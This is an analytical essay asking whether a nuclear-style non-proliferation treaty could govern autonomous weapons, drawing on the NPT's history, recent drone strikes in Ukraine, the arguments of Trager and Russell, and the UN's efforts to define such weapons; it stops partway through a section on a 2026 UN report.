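# Could non-proliferation treaties be applied to autonomous weapons and other automated military technology?

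## What non-proliferation treaties do, and what autonomous weapons are

A non-proliferation treaty aims to stop a weapon from spreading to more states or armed groups, while letting those that already have it keep it, at least for a time. The main example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Diplomats usually call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system". No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The NPT is an obvious precedent to consider because nearly every state has joined it and, after more than fifty years, only nine states have nuclear weapons.

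Weapons agreements work in roughly four ways. Some limit who may have a weapon, as the NPT does. Others cap how many each side may have. The New START treaty, which ran from 2011 to February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. A third group bans a weapon, or a use of it, for every party, as the Ottawa Convention of 1997 does for anti-personnel landmines. The fourth group restricts trade but not possession. In the Missile Technology Control Regime, 35 governments have informally agreed to limit exports of longer-range missiles, large drones, and parts for both.

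Most campaigning on autonomous weapons has sought to prohibit them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a ban on all of them, according to Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*. A non-proliferation treaty would instead let the countries that field these weapons today keep fielding them, while requiring all other countries to forgo them. Many campaigners would be less comfortable with that than with a ban.

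### The nuclear regime in outline

The NPT has about 190 parties. The treaty allows five of them (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) to have nuclear weapons, because they had tested one before 1967. The rest have promised never to acquire any. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and all of them except South Sudan have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses declarations, measurements and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. If the IAEA's governing board finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Exporting states also support the treaty through informal supplier groups, which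 agree on what their members will not sell and to whom. The largest in the nuclear field, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 member governments.

### Degrees of autonomy

According to the account in Brookings, an autonomous weapon needs only a sensor, a way to process what the sensor picks up, and a payload that the result sets off. It is useful to add a step between the processing and the payload, the decision to attack, because this is where a human operator may or may not have a say.

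The landmine is the oldest common example. In the American Civil War, Confederate forces laid a mine called the Rains Patent, a sheet-iron case with a brass cap sealed in beeswax. It exploded when a Union soldier stepped on it hard enough. The fuse alone handled sensing, processing and decision. Engineers would call such a weapon automatic because it has one fixed response to one simple stimulus. It cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

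A remote-controlled drone is at the other end. The pilot watches a video feed, picks the target and steers. Some weapons fall between the two, working by themselves while a person watches. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles once the crew has switched it to that mode, and the crew can stop it. Navies accept this because the weapon can react faster than a person. Brookings notes that a person needs about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, while one German system for protecting vehicles can respond to a rocket-propelled grenade in less than one millisecond.

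When a weapon operates fully autonomously, nobody needs to approve the attack, and often nobody could stop it. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds a target. It homes in on radar signals. Its operators choose where and when to launch it, but not which radar it hits.

Many of the drones now flying in Ukraine fall between remote control and the Harpy. They use terminal guidance, in which the operator finds a target through the camera and locks on to it, and software steers the drone over the last stretch. This helps when enemy jamming cuts the radio link. Under the definition used here, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. But the step to autonomy is small and may require only a change of software.

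A weapon does not always stay in one category. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that one loitering munition may switch, depending on the mission, between a mode in which a human authorises the attack and a mode in which the software carries it out. The paper also reports that critics find the definition the United States has submitted to the UN, which is close to the one above, so broad that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

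Simmons-Edler and colleagues would treat the Harpy differently from newer systems because it follows a simple tracking rule, which makes its behaviour predictable. A drone that recognises vehicles or people with machine learning uses criteria learned from a large set of example images, and those criteria can fail in conditions the examples did not cover. A model trained on forest scenes may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Fog, branches or an unusual colour may also cause errors. Such failures are hard to foresee, partly because developers cannot fully inspect how these models reach a result. Much of the present worry about civilians concerns these newer systems, although the word "autonomous" covers both kinds.

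### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first reported attack by one of the newer autonomous weapons was in Libya in March 2020, though it is not certain that the attack happened. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones had "hunted down" convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops as they retreated from forces allied with the government in Tripoli. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon system and said that its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

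Turkey denies having used the Kargu-2 in this way but, as Brookings reads its position, seems to accept that the drone can operate autonomously. The manufacturer has advertised the drone's use of machine learning to classify objects. The panel mentioned remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons in the same sentence, so its account does not establish which of them struck which convoy. The panel also did not say whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone or publish evidence of what mode the drones were flying in, though newspapers described a "Terminator-style" drone.

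The case supports the fairly modest conclusion that by 2020 a middle-sized arms exporter was selling a drone that could plausibly pick its own targets, and that the drone had appeared in a civil war in a country under a UN arms embargo. The case also matters for any treaty that would need inspectors, because investigators with a UN mandate could not publicly establish whether a human had made the decision.

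### Battlefield use in 2026

Most of the newer evidence comes from Ukraine. Drones make 95% of battlefield strikes there, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (reported in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, including those that a pilot steers all the way to the target, so it does not measure autonomy. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for terminal guidance, after an operator has chosen the target. Russia and Ukraine have both deployed semi-autonomous drones, but fully autonomous ones do not yet dominate the battlefield, according to McAuliffe (2026) in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*.

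The best-documented exception is a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a student and two men. Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of several drones from these attacks and concluded that the drones had picked their final targets without an operator. The drones carried cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for civilian robotics at a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, and the experts said they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the system could recognise and attack.

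From this they concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that the software was to look for propane tanks on the final approach. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

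Many outlets carried the story, but they relied on the same *New York Times* investigation, and the people who examined the wreckage were Ukrainian. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the remains of the one that killed the three. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its product, which is good independent evidence about the hardware but not about what the software did on 6 July. The autonomy was also narrow, since a person chose the petrol station and the software had only to choose an object within it. If the reconstruction is right, the drone still meets the definition, because no human selected the object it would hit.

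The evidence that autonomous weapons have killed soldiers is much weaker. A Ukrainian drone engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had flown at Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no video link and no human oversight. He said operators later sent piloted drones to look and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes his statements as the only evidence of such deaths. He works in the industry that would build and sell these drones, so his account is best treated as a claim for now.

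Ukraine's official position is also unclear. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the last stage. Yet Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

There is less evidence from outside Ukraine. Israel was the first country to use a drone swarm in combat, in May 2021, with small drones that communicated with one another and carried a mix of sensors and weapons. But drones in a swarm can coordinate with one another while a person still chooses the targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with publicly documented AI or unmanned capabilities, using data from 2019 to 2024, and mark 14 of them as deployed. The makers include Estonia, Iran, Turkey and Ukraine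 as well as the United States, Russia and China, so the technology has spread well beyond the great powers. In that list, "deployed" means that the platform is in service, which doesn't prove that it picks its own targets. The Russian Lancet, a loitering munition that Russia has used widely in Ukraine, "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. The Estonian THeMIS, a ground vehicle, has autonomous navigation and only "potentially" autonomous targeting.

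Some of the most consequential automation may be in battle-management software rather than in the weapon. Ukraine's DELTA and Russia's Svod combine reports from drones and other sensors on a live map and help to pass targets to artillery. Both sides say the software offers options and the commander decides. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, said in an Al Jazeera article that appears in Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026) that it is "impossible to find out" how far this is true. She added that commanders under time pressure often do what the AI suggests. If she is right, a human can approve every strike and still have little influence on the outcome, and a treaty that covered only drones would not address this.

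McAuliffe thinks it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on a single battlefield within the next few years. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027. So far, the record consists of widespread use of terminal guidance, one autonomous strike backed by good evidence, and a number of tests and claims.

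The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia has little in common with the weapons the NPT covers. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states can make only in specialised plants and inspectors can weigh and count. The drone needed an airframe, a camera, some code and a civilian computer that Nvidia says it cannot trace after resale. States developed the nuclear regime's bargain, definitions, export controls, inspections and penalties around the bomb and its materials. Which of these depend on features of nuclear weapons that autonomous weapons lack?

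## The bargain: some states keep the weapon and the rest forgo it

Roughly 185 parties to the NPT gave up the right to nuclear weapons, although on paper the treaty looks like a poor deal for them. Allies of the superpowers, ambitious middle powers and small states accepted it for different reasons, which are probably the best guide to whether governments would accept a similar deal for autonomous weapons.

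### What each side promised

Article I prohibits the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping or encouraging any other state to make or acquire them. Article II prohibits all other parties from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking help in making them. Article III requires those other parties to accept IAEA safeguards.

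In return, Article IV confirms that every party may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties that can help must share equipment, materials and knowledge, with particular regard for developing countries. Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament. This promise is less firm than Article II, which a state plainly breaks if it builds a bomb. Article VI only requires negotiations, with no deadline and no list of weapons to scrap.

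Article IX of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. According to Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, the United States and the Soviet Union first proposed this definition in a joint draft of 24 August 1967. The cutoff was almost eight months past when other governments saw it, so no state could rush a test to qualify. India exploded its first device in 1974 and would still have to join as a state without nuclear weapons. South Africa built several bombs, gave them up, and joined on those terms.

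### Why Washington and Moscow drafted it together

Ireland had called for an agreement of this kind since the 1950s, but the superpowers took longer to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a serious risk to themselves (Gibbons, 2021). Both had at first refused to give nuclear weapons to anyone else. That policy began to weaken at the end of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union promised to help China get them, according to *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025).

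In the early 1960s, American and Soviet officials feared that many more states could soon acquire nuclear weapons. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, reports that the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy in February 1963 to expect eight more nuclear states within ten years. A month later Kennedy spoke publicly of as many as 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. The Soviet foreign ministry listed ten countries that might soon start production, including India, Japan, Sweden and Israel, and considered West Germany the most dangerous.

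The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* describes preventing a West German bomb as a key concern in both East and West. The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a multilateral force, in which NATO members would jointly own nuclear weapons. Washington hoped the force would give West Germany a say in nuclear planning and so remove its reason to build a bomb. Moscow saw the force as a way for West Germany to get one.

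The breakthrough came in the autumn of 1966, when a small working group led by William Foster for the United States and Alexei Roshchin for the Soviet Union met in Foster's room at the Waldorf Astoria in New York. According to Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, they tried several versions of Article I. The Soviet side wanted to mention military alliances by name, but President Johnson would not agree. Eventually both sides accepted a ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out the multilateral force without mentioning it and, as the American official Glenn Seaborg put it, "without poking the Germans on the nose". Articles I and II were ready by December, and their substance did not change again.

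Moscow also made a concession. The United States told its allies that the treaty would still allow American warheads on allied soil, under the American president's control, and NATO consultations about nuclear war. The Soviet negotiators knew of this interpretation and did not contest it. In Alberque's account, the Soviet Union gave up its larger aim of weakening NATO in exchange for an assurance that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime.

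Other states had more influence over the rest of the text. None of the early superpower drafts obliged anyone to disarm. Egypt asked for a disarmament article in March 1966, and in August the eight non-aligned members of the negotiating committee supported the idea. Mexico drafted an article in September 1967, and the superpowers accepted its general idea but removed its list of specific measures. Sweden then got the words "at an early date" added, but Romania's request for concrete reductions within five years was unsuccessful. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly voted 95 to four in favour of the treaty, with 21 abstentions.

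The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the close cooperation between the two superpowers as collusion. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, summarise their argument that each superpower wanted to share the burden of enforcement and feared that the other would exploit it if it acted alone. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to each side's ability, by then, to destroy the other. The two accounts are compatible on the point that matters most here, that both powers expected to be safer if neither armed its allies with nuclear weapons.

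### What allies and small states received

The superpowers' allies got protection. According to Hunt's *The Nuclear Club*, the Johnson administration reaffirmed in 1968 that it would respond with its full armed might to nuclear threats against NATO members or Japan, and stressed that this "nuclear umbrella" was linked to the allies' own restraint. Allies also came under pressure. According to an American background paper, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (April 1967), the West Germans saw little benefit in the treaty for themselves but knew they would face tremendous pressure to sign. Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan among the partners that the United States coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programmes.

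States outside the alliances got much less. The Security Council passed a resolution on nuclear threats and attacks, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made matching declarations. H. R. Vohra, the Washington correspondent of the *Times of India*, saw that the treaty would divide the world into three groups: the nuclear powers, the allies they protected, and countries with no dependable promise of protection. India, which was in the last group, never signed the treaty. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later.

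Many poorer countries still found the treaty attractive. Most of the 124 states at the UN in 1968 had little chance of building a bomb, so they gave up almost nothing. Hunt argues that they were receptive to the idea that only the superpowers could restrain their stronger neighbours. They also hoped that nuclear power would speed up their development. This hope mattered a great deal to some middle powers. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, said in 1967 that his government could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid" but not a similar division in the peaceful uses of the atom.

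Diplomats disagreed from the start about which part of the exchange was essential. The American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, told the General Assembly that the treaty had three purposes: to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, promote peaceful nuclear energy and advance disarmament. Later the same day, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, described its one dominant purpose as closing every route to the bomb. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need something to offer in place of nuclear energy if Goldberg was right, but might succeed with security benefits alone if Kuznetsov was.

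### Trager's case for the same approach

The political scientist Robert Trager made the fullest argument for a non-proliferation treaty on autonomous weapons in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022). He worries that an army that does not need an operator for each drone can build very large numbers of them and train them to coordinate in swarms. He also worries that designers cannot be sure how such systems will behave, especially when an enemy is trying to confuse them. And if nobody can tell who sent a drone, he argues, assassinations become easier and victims may retaliate against the wrong party.

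Trager does not think a ban would solve these problems, because major powers rarely give up a useful weapon that has no substitute. They could sign the Biological Weapons Convention, he argues, because they already had nuclear weapons for the same purpose. Autonomous weapons will probably come to do things no other weapon can. Major powers will therefore keep them, and smaller powers will keep them too if they fear their rivals will.

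Trager would therefore authorise a small number of states to develop and even stockpile the weapons. These states would have a reason to police everyone else, since each new holder would reduce their advantage. Countries that went without would receive security guarantees, as American allies did under the NPT. He wants this done fairly soon, because it is easier to keep a technology from spreading than to take it away from armies that already have it.

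In a reply to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, printed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Trager recommends non-proliferation first and norms against use second. He argues that if effective autonomous weapons are common, rivals will use them and the norms will lose their power. He thinks the nuclear case followed this order. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 2017, might not exist if the NPT had not first kept the number of nuclear states low.

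Trager concedes that a non-proliferation regime may not be able to stop the spread of simple, small-scale uses of AI in drones. He is more hopeful about controlling large swarms, because building hardware on that scale may take the resources of a large state or company. Software is easy to copy, but he thinks a regime that can punish offenders would still slow its spread. GovAI's summary of the proposal, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated*, mentions safety features that prevent copying, restrictions on transfers of sophisticated hardware, and criminal penalties for those who finance proliferation.

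He also offers a variant in which states ban the less sophisticated weapons that many countries could build. The few states able to build advanced ones would then have a special status to protect. In both versions he sees a role for technical safety standards. During the Cold War the United States developed electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission and, in his account, shared them with the Soviet Union. Something similar might make it harder to turn commercial AI products into weapons.

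Trager says this might not work. His premise about major powers fits what has happened since, as Russia and Ukraine have both moved towards more autonomy under the pressure of war. There is much less evidence for the claim that the states allowed to keep the weapons would police the rest. It relies mainly on the nuclear case, in which two superpowers each dominated a bloc of allies.

Collin Douglas reached a similar conclusion as a prediction. In a law-review article, Douglas (2023), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Killer Robots*, compared autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons, landmines and blinding lasers. He looked at conditions that may have helped governments to regulate those earlier weapons:

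- a well-publicised use that left the public with a striking image
- whether the technology had valuable civilian uses
- how much strategic value militaries saw in the weapon
- how long and how widely armies had deployed it
- the risk that rogue states or armed groups would use it
- how campaigners described the problem

Douglas thinks these conditions do not favour a treaty on autonomous weapons in the near future, because people who matter to the decision value the weapons highly and give little weight to their drawbacks. If a treaty does come, he expects it to follow the nuclear precedent and start with non-proliferation. This prediction adds little independent support for Trager, since both reason from the same precedent.

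### When would a state join?

Security guarantees and promises of restraint matter because a government that gives up a weapon wants to know what its rivals will do. Kaplow (2014) describes the core of many international agreements as an exchange in which a state forgoes something so that others will forgo it too. Coe and Vaynman apply this idea to nuclear weapons, arguing that a state will forgo them if it expects the great powers to restrain its rivals as well, because then it does not fall behind.

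A simple calculation makes the logic easier to see. A state should join if

(fall in the chance that its rival arms × harm if the rival arms) + side benefits > value of having the weapon itself.

Suppose a middle-sized state has one rival, and neither has autonomous swarms yet. All the numbers here are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The state would lose 100 if its rival got swarms and gain 50 from having its own. Joining the treaty would bring side benefits, such as trade and technical help, worth 10. If the state stays out, there is an 80% chance that its rival gets swarms.

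With strong enforcement, joining cuts that chance from 80% to 20%. The fall of 60 percentage points is worth 60, and the side benefits add 10. The total of 70 is more than 50, so the state joins. With weak enforcement, joining cuts the chance only to 50%, so the total is 30 plus 10, or 40, and the state stays out. It does so because it has less confidence in its rival's restraint, not because the weapon has changed or the state has become more aggressive. The break-even point is a fall of 40 percentage points.

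| Invented case | Chance that the rival arms, outside → inside the treaty | Gain from joining | Value of own weapon | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enforcement | 80% → 20% | 60 + 10 = 70 | 50 | Joins |
| Weak enforcement | 80% → 50% | 30 + 10 = 40 | 50 | Stays out |
| Weak enforcement, but an ally promises protection | 80% → 50% | 18 + 10 = 28 | 20 | Joins |
| Rival is a permitted holder | 100% → 100% | 0 + 10 = 10 | 50 | Stays out |

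In the third row, a powerful ally has promised to defend the state. The state's own swarms are then worth only 20 to it, and its rival's swarms would do it only 60 in harm, so it joins even though enforcement is weak. American protection had roughly this effect on West Germany and Japan.

The case in the last row is the most troublesome for Trager's proposal. If the treaty allows a state's rival to keep the weapon, joining does not reduce the threat from that rival. India faced this problem with China, and Ukraine would face it with Russia, which would surely insist on being a permitted holder.

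The calculation leaves out national pride, and it treats the weapon as worth the same whether or not the rival has one. In practice, governments would also have to guess the chances. Kaplow suggests that they learn from a regime's track record, but a new treaty has none. The NPT's drafters reduced this problem by delaying its entry into force until 43 states had ratified it, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. West Germany, Italy and Japan waited longer, and ratified the treaty some years after it opened for signature.

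### Who would be allowed to keep the weapons?

By 1967 only five states had tested a nuclear bomb, and a nuclear test is hard to hide. Estonia, Iran and Turkey are already among the makers of systems with some documented autonomy. An older count by supporters of a ban, in The Nation's *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots*, found more than 380 partly autonomous systems in use or in development across at least 12 countries. "Partly autonomous" is a broad category, so the number of states with weapons that select their own targets may be much smaller. But any state close to having such weapons would argue that it already had them and should be allowed to keep them.

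A cut-off date in the future would make matters worse, because states would have an incentive to race to qualify before it. Stanford FSI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in a student policy journal, points out that the NPT left its "haves" at the negotiating table and made most of the "have-nots" subject to the rules. Governments that remember this are likely to speed up their research, partly to gain influence over the eventual rules. A date in the past, as in the NPT, would remove the incentive to race, but today's drone makers would have to agree on a date that some of them had missed.

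Trager's best reply is that the number of holders depends on which weapon the treaty covers. Very few states could build and coordinate a swarm of thousands, so a treaty on swarms could still have a short list of permitted holders. But that treaty would be much narrower, and it would not have covered the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia.

The permitted holders also might not police anyone. Drone makers earn money and influence from exports, and The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* argues that the United States should share some autonomous weapons widely with its allies while working aggressively to stop the spread of others. This might be sensible American policy, but it would violate a rule like Article I, which forbids transfers to anyone, including allies.

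Competition between the United States, China and Russia is a further difficulty. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that it is eroding the cooperation on which the nuclear regime depended. *A subtle call to greatness*, by Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, finds that states that refused to join the regime could escape pressure during the Cold War, when there were two superpowers, and that American non-proliferation policy became much stronger once there was only one. With three or more major holders, a state that wanted the weapon could probably find a patron.

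### Small states and cheap drones

Most of the states that signed the NPT could not realistically get a nuclear bomb, but they can get a drone that finds its own target. For a small army, such a drone may be one of the few affordable ways to counter a larger one. Ukraine is the clearest example. In the calculation above, the weapon therefore has a high value for the same states that a two-class treaty would require to give it up.

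Security guarantees could in principle make up for this, but they would be more demanding than nuclear ones. A nuclear umbrella relies on a threat that the protector hopes never to carry out. Armies use drones every day, in border clashes and civil wars as well as major invasions, so a protector would have to send forces or weapons repeatedly. Allies have already promised to defend NATO members and Japan, so a further guarantee might add little to existing commitments. The states that Vohra worried about still have no such promise.

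Ukraine has particular reason to be sceptical. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A Ukrainian government is unlikely to give up a working weapon in return for a similar promise.

Trager's concession about simple drones would make joining easier. If the treaty exempted them, Ukraine could keep most of what it uses now and would give up only advanced swarms. But a state can develop a swarm in small steps, through better software and more drones, and each step may look like an improvement to a permitted weapon. Switzerland raised a related concern about the NPT in 1967, when it argued against an indefinite treaty on a technology that was changing so quickly. The drafters settled on 25 years, followed by a conference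 to decide on an extension. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a much shorter first term.

### What could replace nuclear energy?

The NPT could offer civilian nuclear technology to states that cared little about the bomb. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have no obvious equivalent to offer. The related civilian technology consists largely of cameras, small computers and software that anyone can buy, so a government doesn't need to join a treaty to get it. Export controls could even leave members worse off than they are today, unless the treaty guaranteed them access.

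One candidate is access to the most advanced AI chips, which are harder to obtain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an NPT-style agreement under which only states that comply with its rules could get such chips. The proposal aims to keep the most capable AI systems out of places where they might be unsafe and has little to do with drones, but negotiators could borrow the idea and offer chips to states that give up autonomous swarms. This might appeal to a country that wants its own AI industry, but would do little to restrain one content with cheap computers like those in the Russian drones.

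The lack of a counterpart is a real weakness, though perhaps not a fatal one. In the example with strong enforcement, the state would still join if the side benefits were zero, because 60 is more than 50. West Germany joined a treaty in which it saw little benefit, mainly because of alliance ties and pressure. Nuclear energy has also both helped and hurt non-proliferation. Trager notes that some critics blame the sharing of civilian nuclear technology for weapons programmes that would not otherwise have existed, a problem that a treaty on autonomous weapons would at least avoid.

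### Resentment, and the case for equal rules

A treaty that divides states into two classes will offend many of them. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, called the NPT a new type of colonialism, and Japan complained that it would lack a moral grounding if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament. Both countries eventually joined, which is the strongest evidence that resentment need not prevent a treaty. But most of the NPT's early supporters could not have built the weapon they gave up, whereas they could build drones. Many of them also now support banning autonomous weapons for everyone, and a two-class treaty would require them to endorse weapons they want to outlaw.

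GovAI suggests that states could combine the two approaches by agreeing on non-proliferation first and adding a prohibition later, as happened with nuclear weapons. That precedent is not very encouraging for those who want equality. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 prohibition treaty, and the five permitted holders still have their weapons more than fifty years after Article VI took effect. Governments that know this history would probably want a version of Article VI with dates, which Romania failed to get in 1968.

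Stuart Russell wants the same rule to apply to every state from the start. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them. Because nobody has to supervise each one, a small group could release them all at once to kill, for example, every male in a city aged 12 to 60. Russell therefore thinks such weapons could be cheap weapons of mass destruction.

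Russell appeals to the self-interest of the major powers more than to their conscience. He recalls that the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 after scientists warned that they would become a cheap means of mass killing that anyone could acquire. Small autonomous weapons, he argues, would pose a similar threat to today's dominant military powers. He also thinks a simple ban on all such weapons is easier to defend. If states agreed to a treaty that let some of them use the weapons, they would be accepting that machines may decide whom to kill, which would weaken the stigma.

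In 2019 Russell met supporters and opponents of a ban at the Boston home of the physicist Max Tegmark, where they discussed a compromise that would set a minimum size and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. A size limit would ban tiny anti-personnel drones for everyone but leave the major powers free to develop autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell calls this better than nothing, but he expects that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit and that a black market would appear.

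The disagreement between Russell and Trager depends largely on whether the major powers have a substitute for the banned weapons. Trager would say that the ban on biological weapons is not a precedent for autonomous ones, because nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. He seems to be right about drones that hunt vehicles at the front, since a nuclear weapon cannot do that job. He is less clearly right about swarms that kill civilians by the thousand, because a nuclear power can already threaten mass killing and would gain little from a cheap way to do it that its enemies could copy. Banning small anti-personnel weapons for every state would therefore require the major powers to give up much less than a ban on all autonomous weapons would, and it would not need a list of states allowed to keep them.

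## Defining the weapon to be controlled

The NPT does not define a nuclear weapon, and its drafters had little need to, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and inspectors can monitor the bomb's materials without deciding when a set of parts becomes a weapon. The drafters added the words "other nuclear explosive devices" to close the most obvious loophole, which was that a state could build a bomb and claim it was for civilian work such as digging canals.

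Autonomy is a property that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Douglas illustrates this with a soldier holding a rifle, where the rifle is the weapon and the soldier is the system that operates it. An army automates the pair by replacing the soldier with a computer program that can hold, aim and fire the same rifle. A treaty on autonomous weapons therefore has to describe a soldier's job, which is much harder than describing an object.

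The main talks on a definition take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states decide by consensus, wants a definition mainly to set the scope of rules on use. Pakistan's delegate said at the group's last session that describing the weapons does not by itself prohibit or permit anything, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The definition would matter much more in a treaty modelled on the NPT, because most states would have to give up every weapon it covered, while any others could spread freely.

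### By technology, by the human's role, or by function

Arms control treaties usually describe weapons by technical features such as range and payload. Douglas doubts that this can work for autonomy, because one machine may switch between modes, and a description detailed enough to distinguish them would be too convoluted to use.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a simpler technical test, limited to weapons that use modern AI. A system meets the test if it cannot function without machine learning or similar methods that bring risks specific to AI, and if that AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force. This includes software that only recommends targets, but excludes the Harpy and probably most ship-defence guns. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also criticise definitions with extreme thresholds, such as one that requires a weapon to expand its own capabilities beyond human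 expectations. A treaty that used this definition would regulate almost nothing, because hardly any weapon in service would meet it.

A more intuitive approach defines autonomy by the human's role. People in the field say that a person is "in the loop" if they approve each attack, "on the loop" if they watch and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither. The most common definition partly follows this approach. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces it to a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Conn (2016) notes in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that this includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The weakness of the approach is that it considers whether a human is involved but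 not how much they contribute, so an officer who approves every target the software suggests is still formally in the loop.

The prevailing approach in Geneva defines the weapon by function. Modern weapons automate navigation, flight control, communications and self-diagnosis, and few people object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore singled out the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. This definition treats an old radar-seeking munition and a new machine-learning drone alike, and it excludes software that influences the choice of target but does not fire.

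The definition also depends on what "select" means. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) finds no authoritative account of the term. Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack tanks in a valley, and the drone finds one and hits it. If selection includes the officer's choice of tanks as a category, the drone did not select the target alone. If it covers only the drone's choice of one tank, the definition ignores the officer's contribution. Sari thinks negotiators should worry less about the list of verbs and more about how operator and machine divide the work. This seems right, but that division is difficult to write into a definition because it changes between missions.

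### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 25 of the report the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technical components that work together and can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, without a human operator intervening. The group had changed its mind several times about which functions to list.

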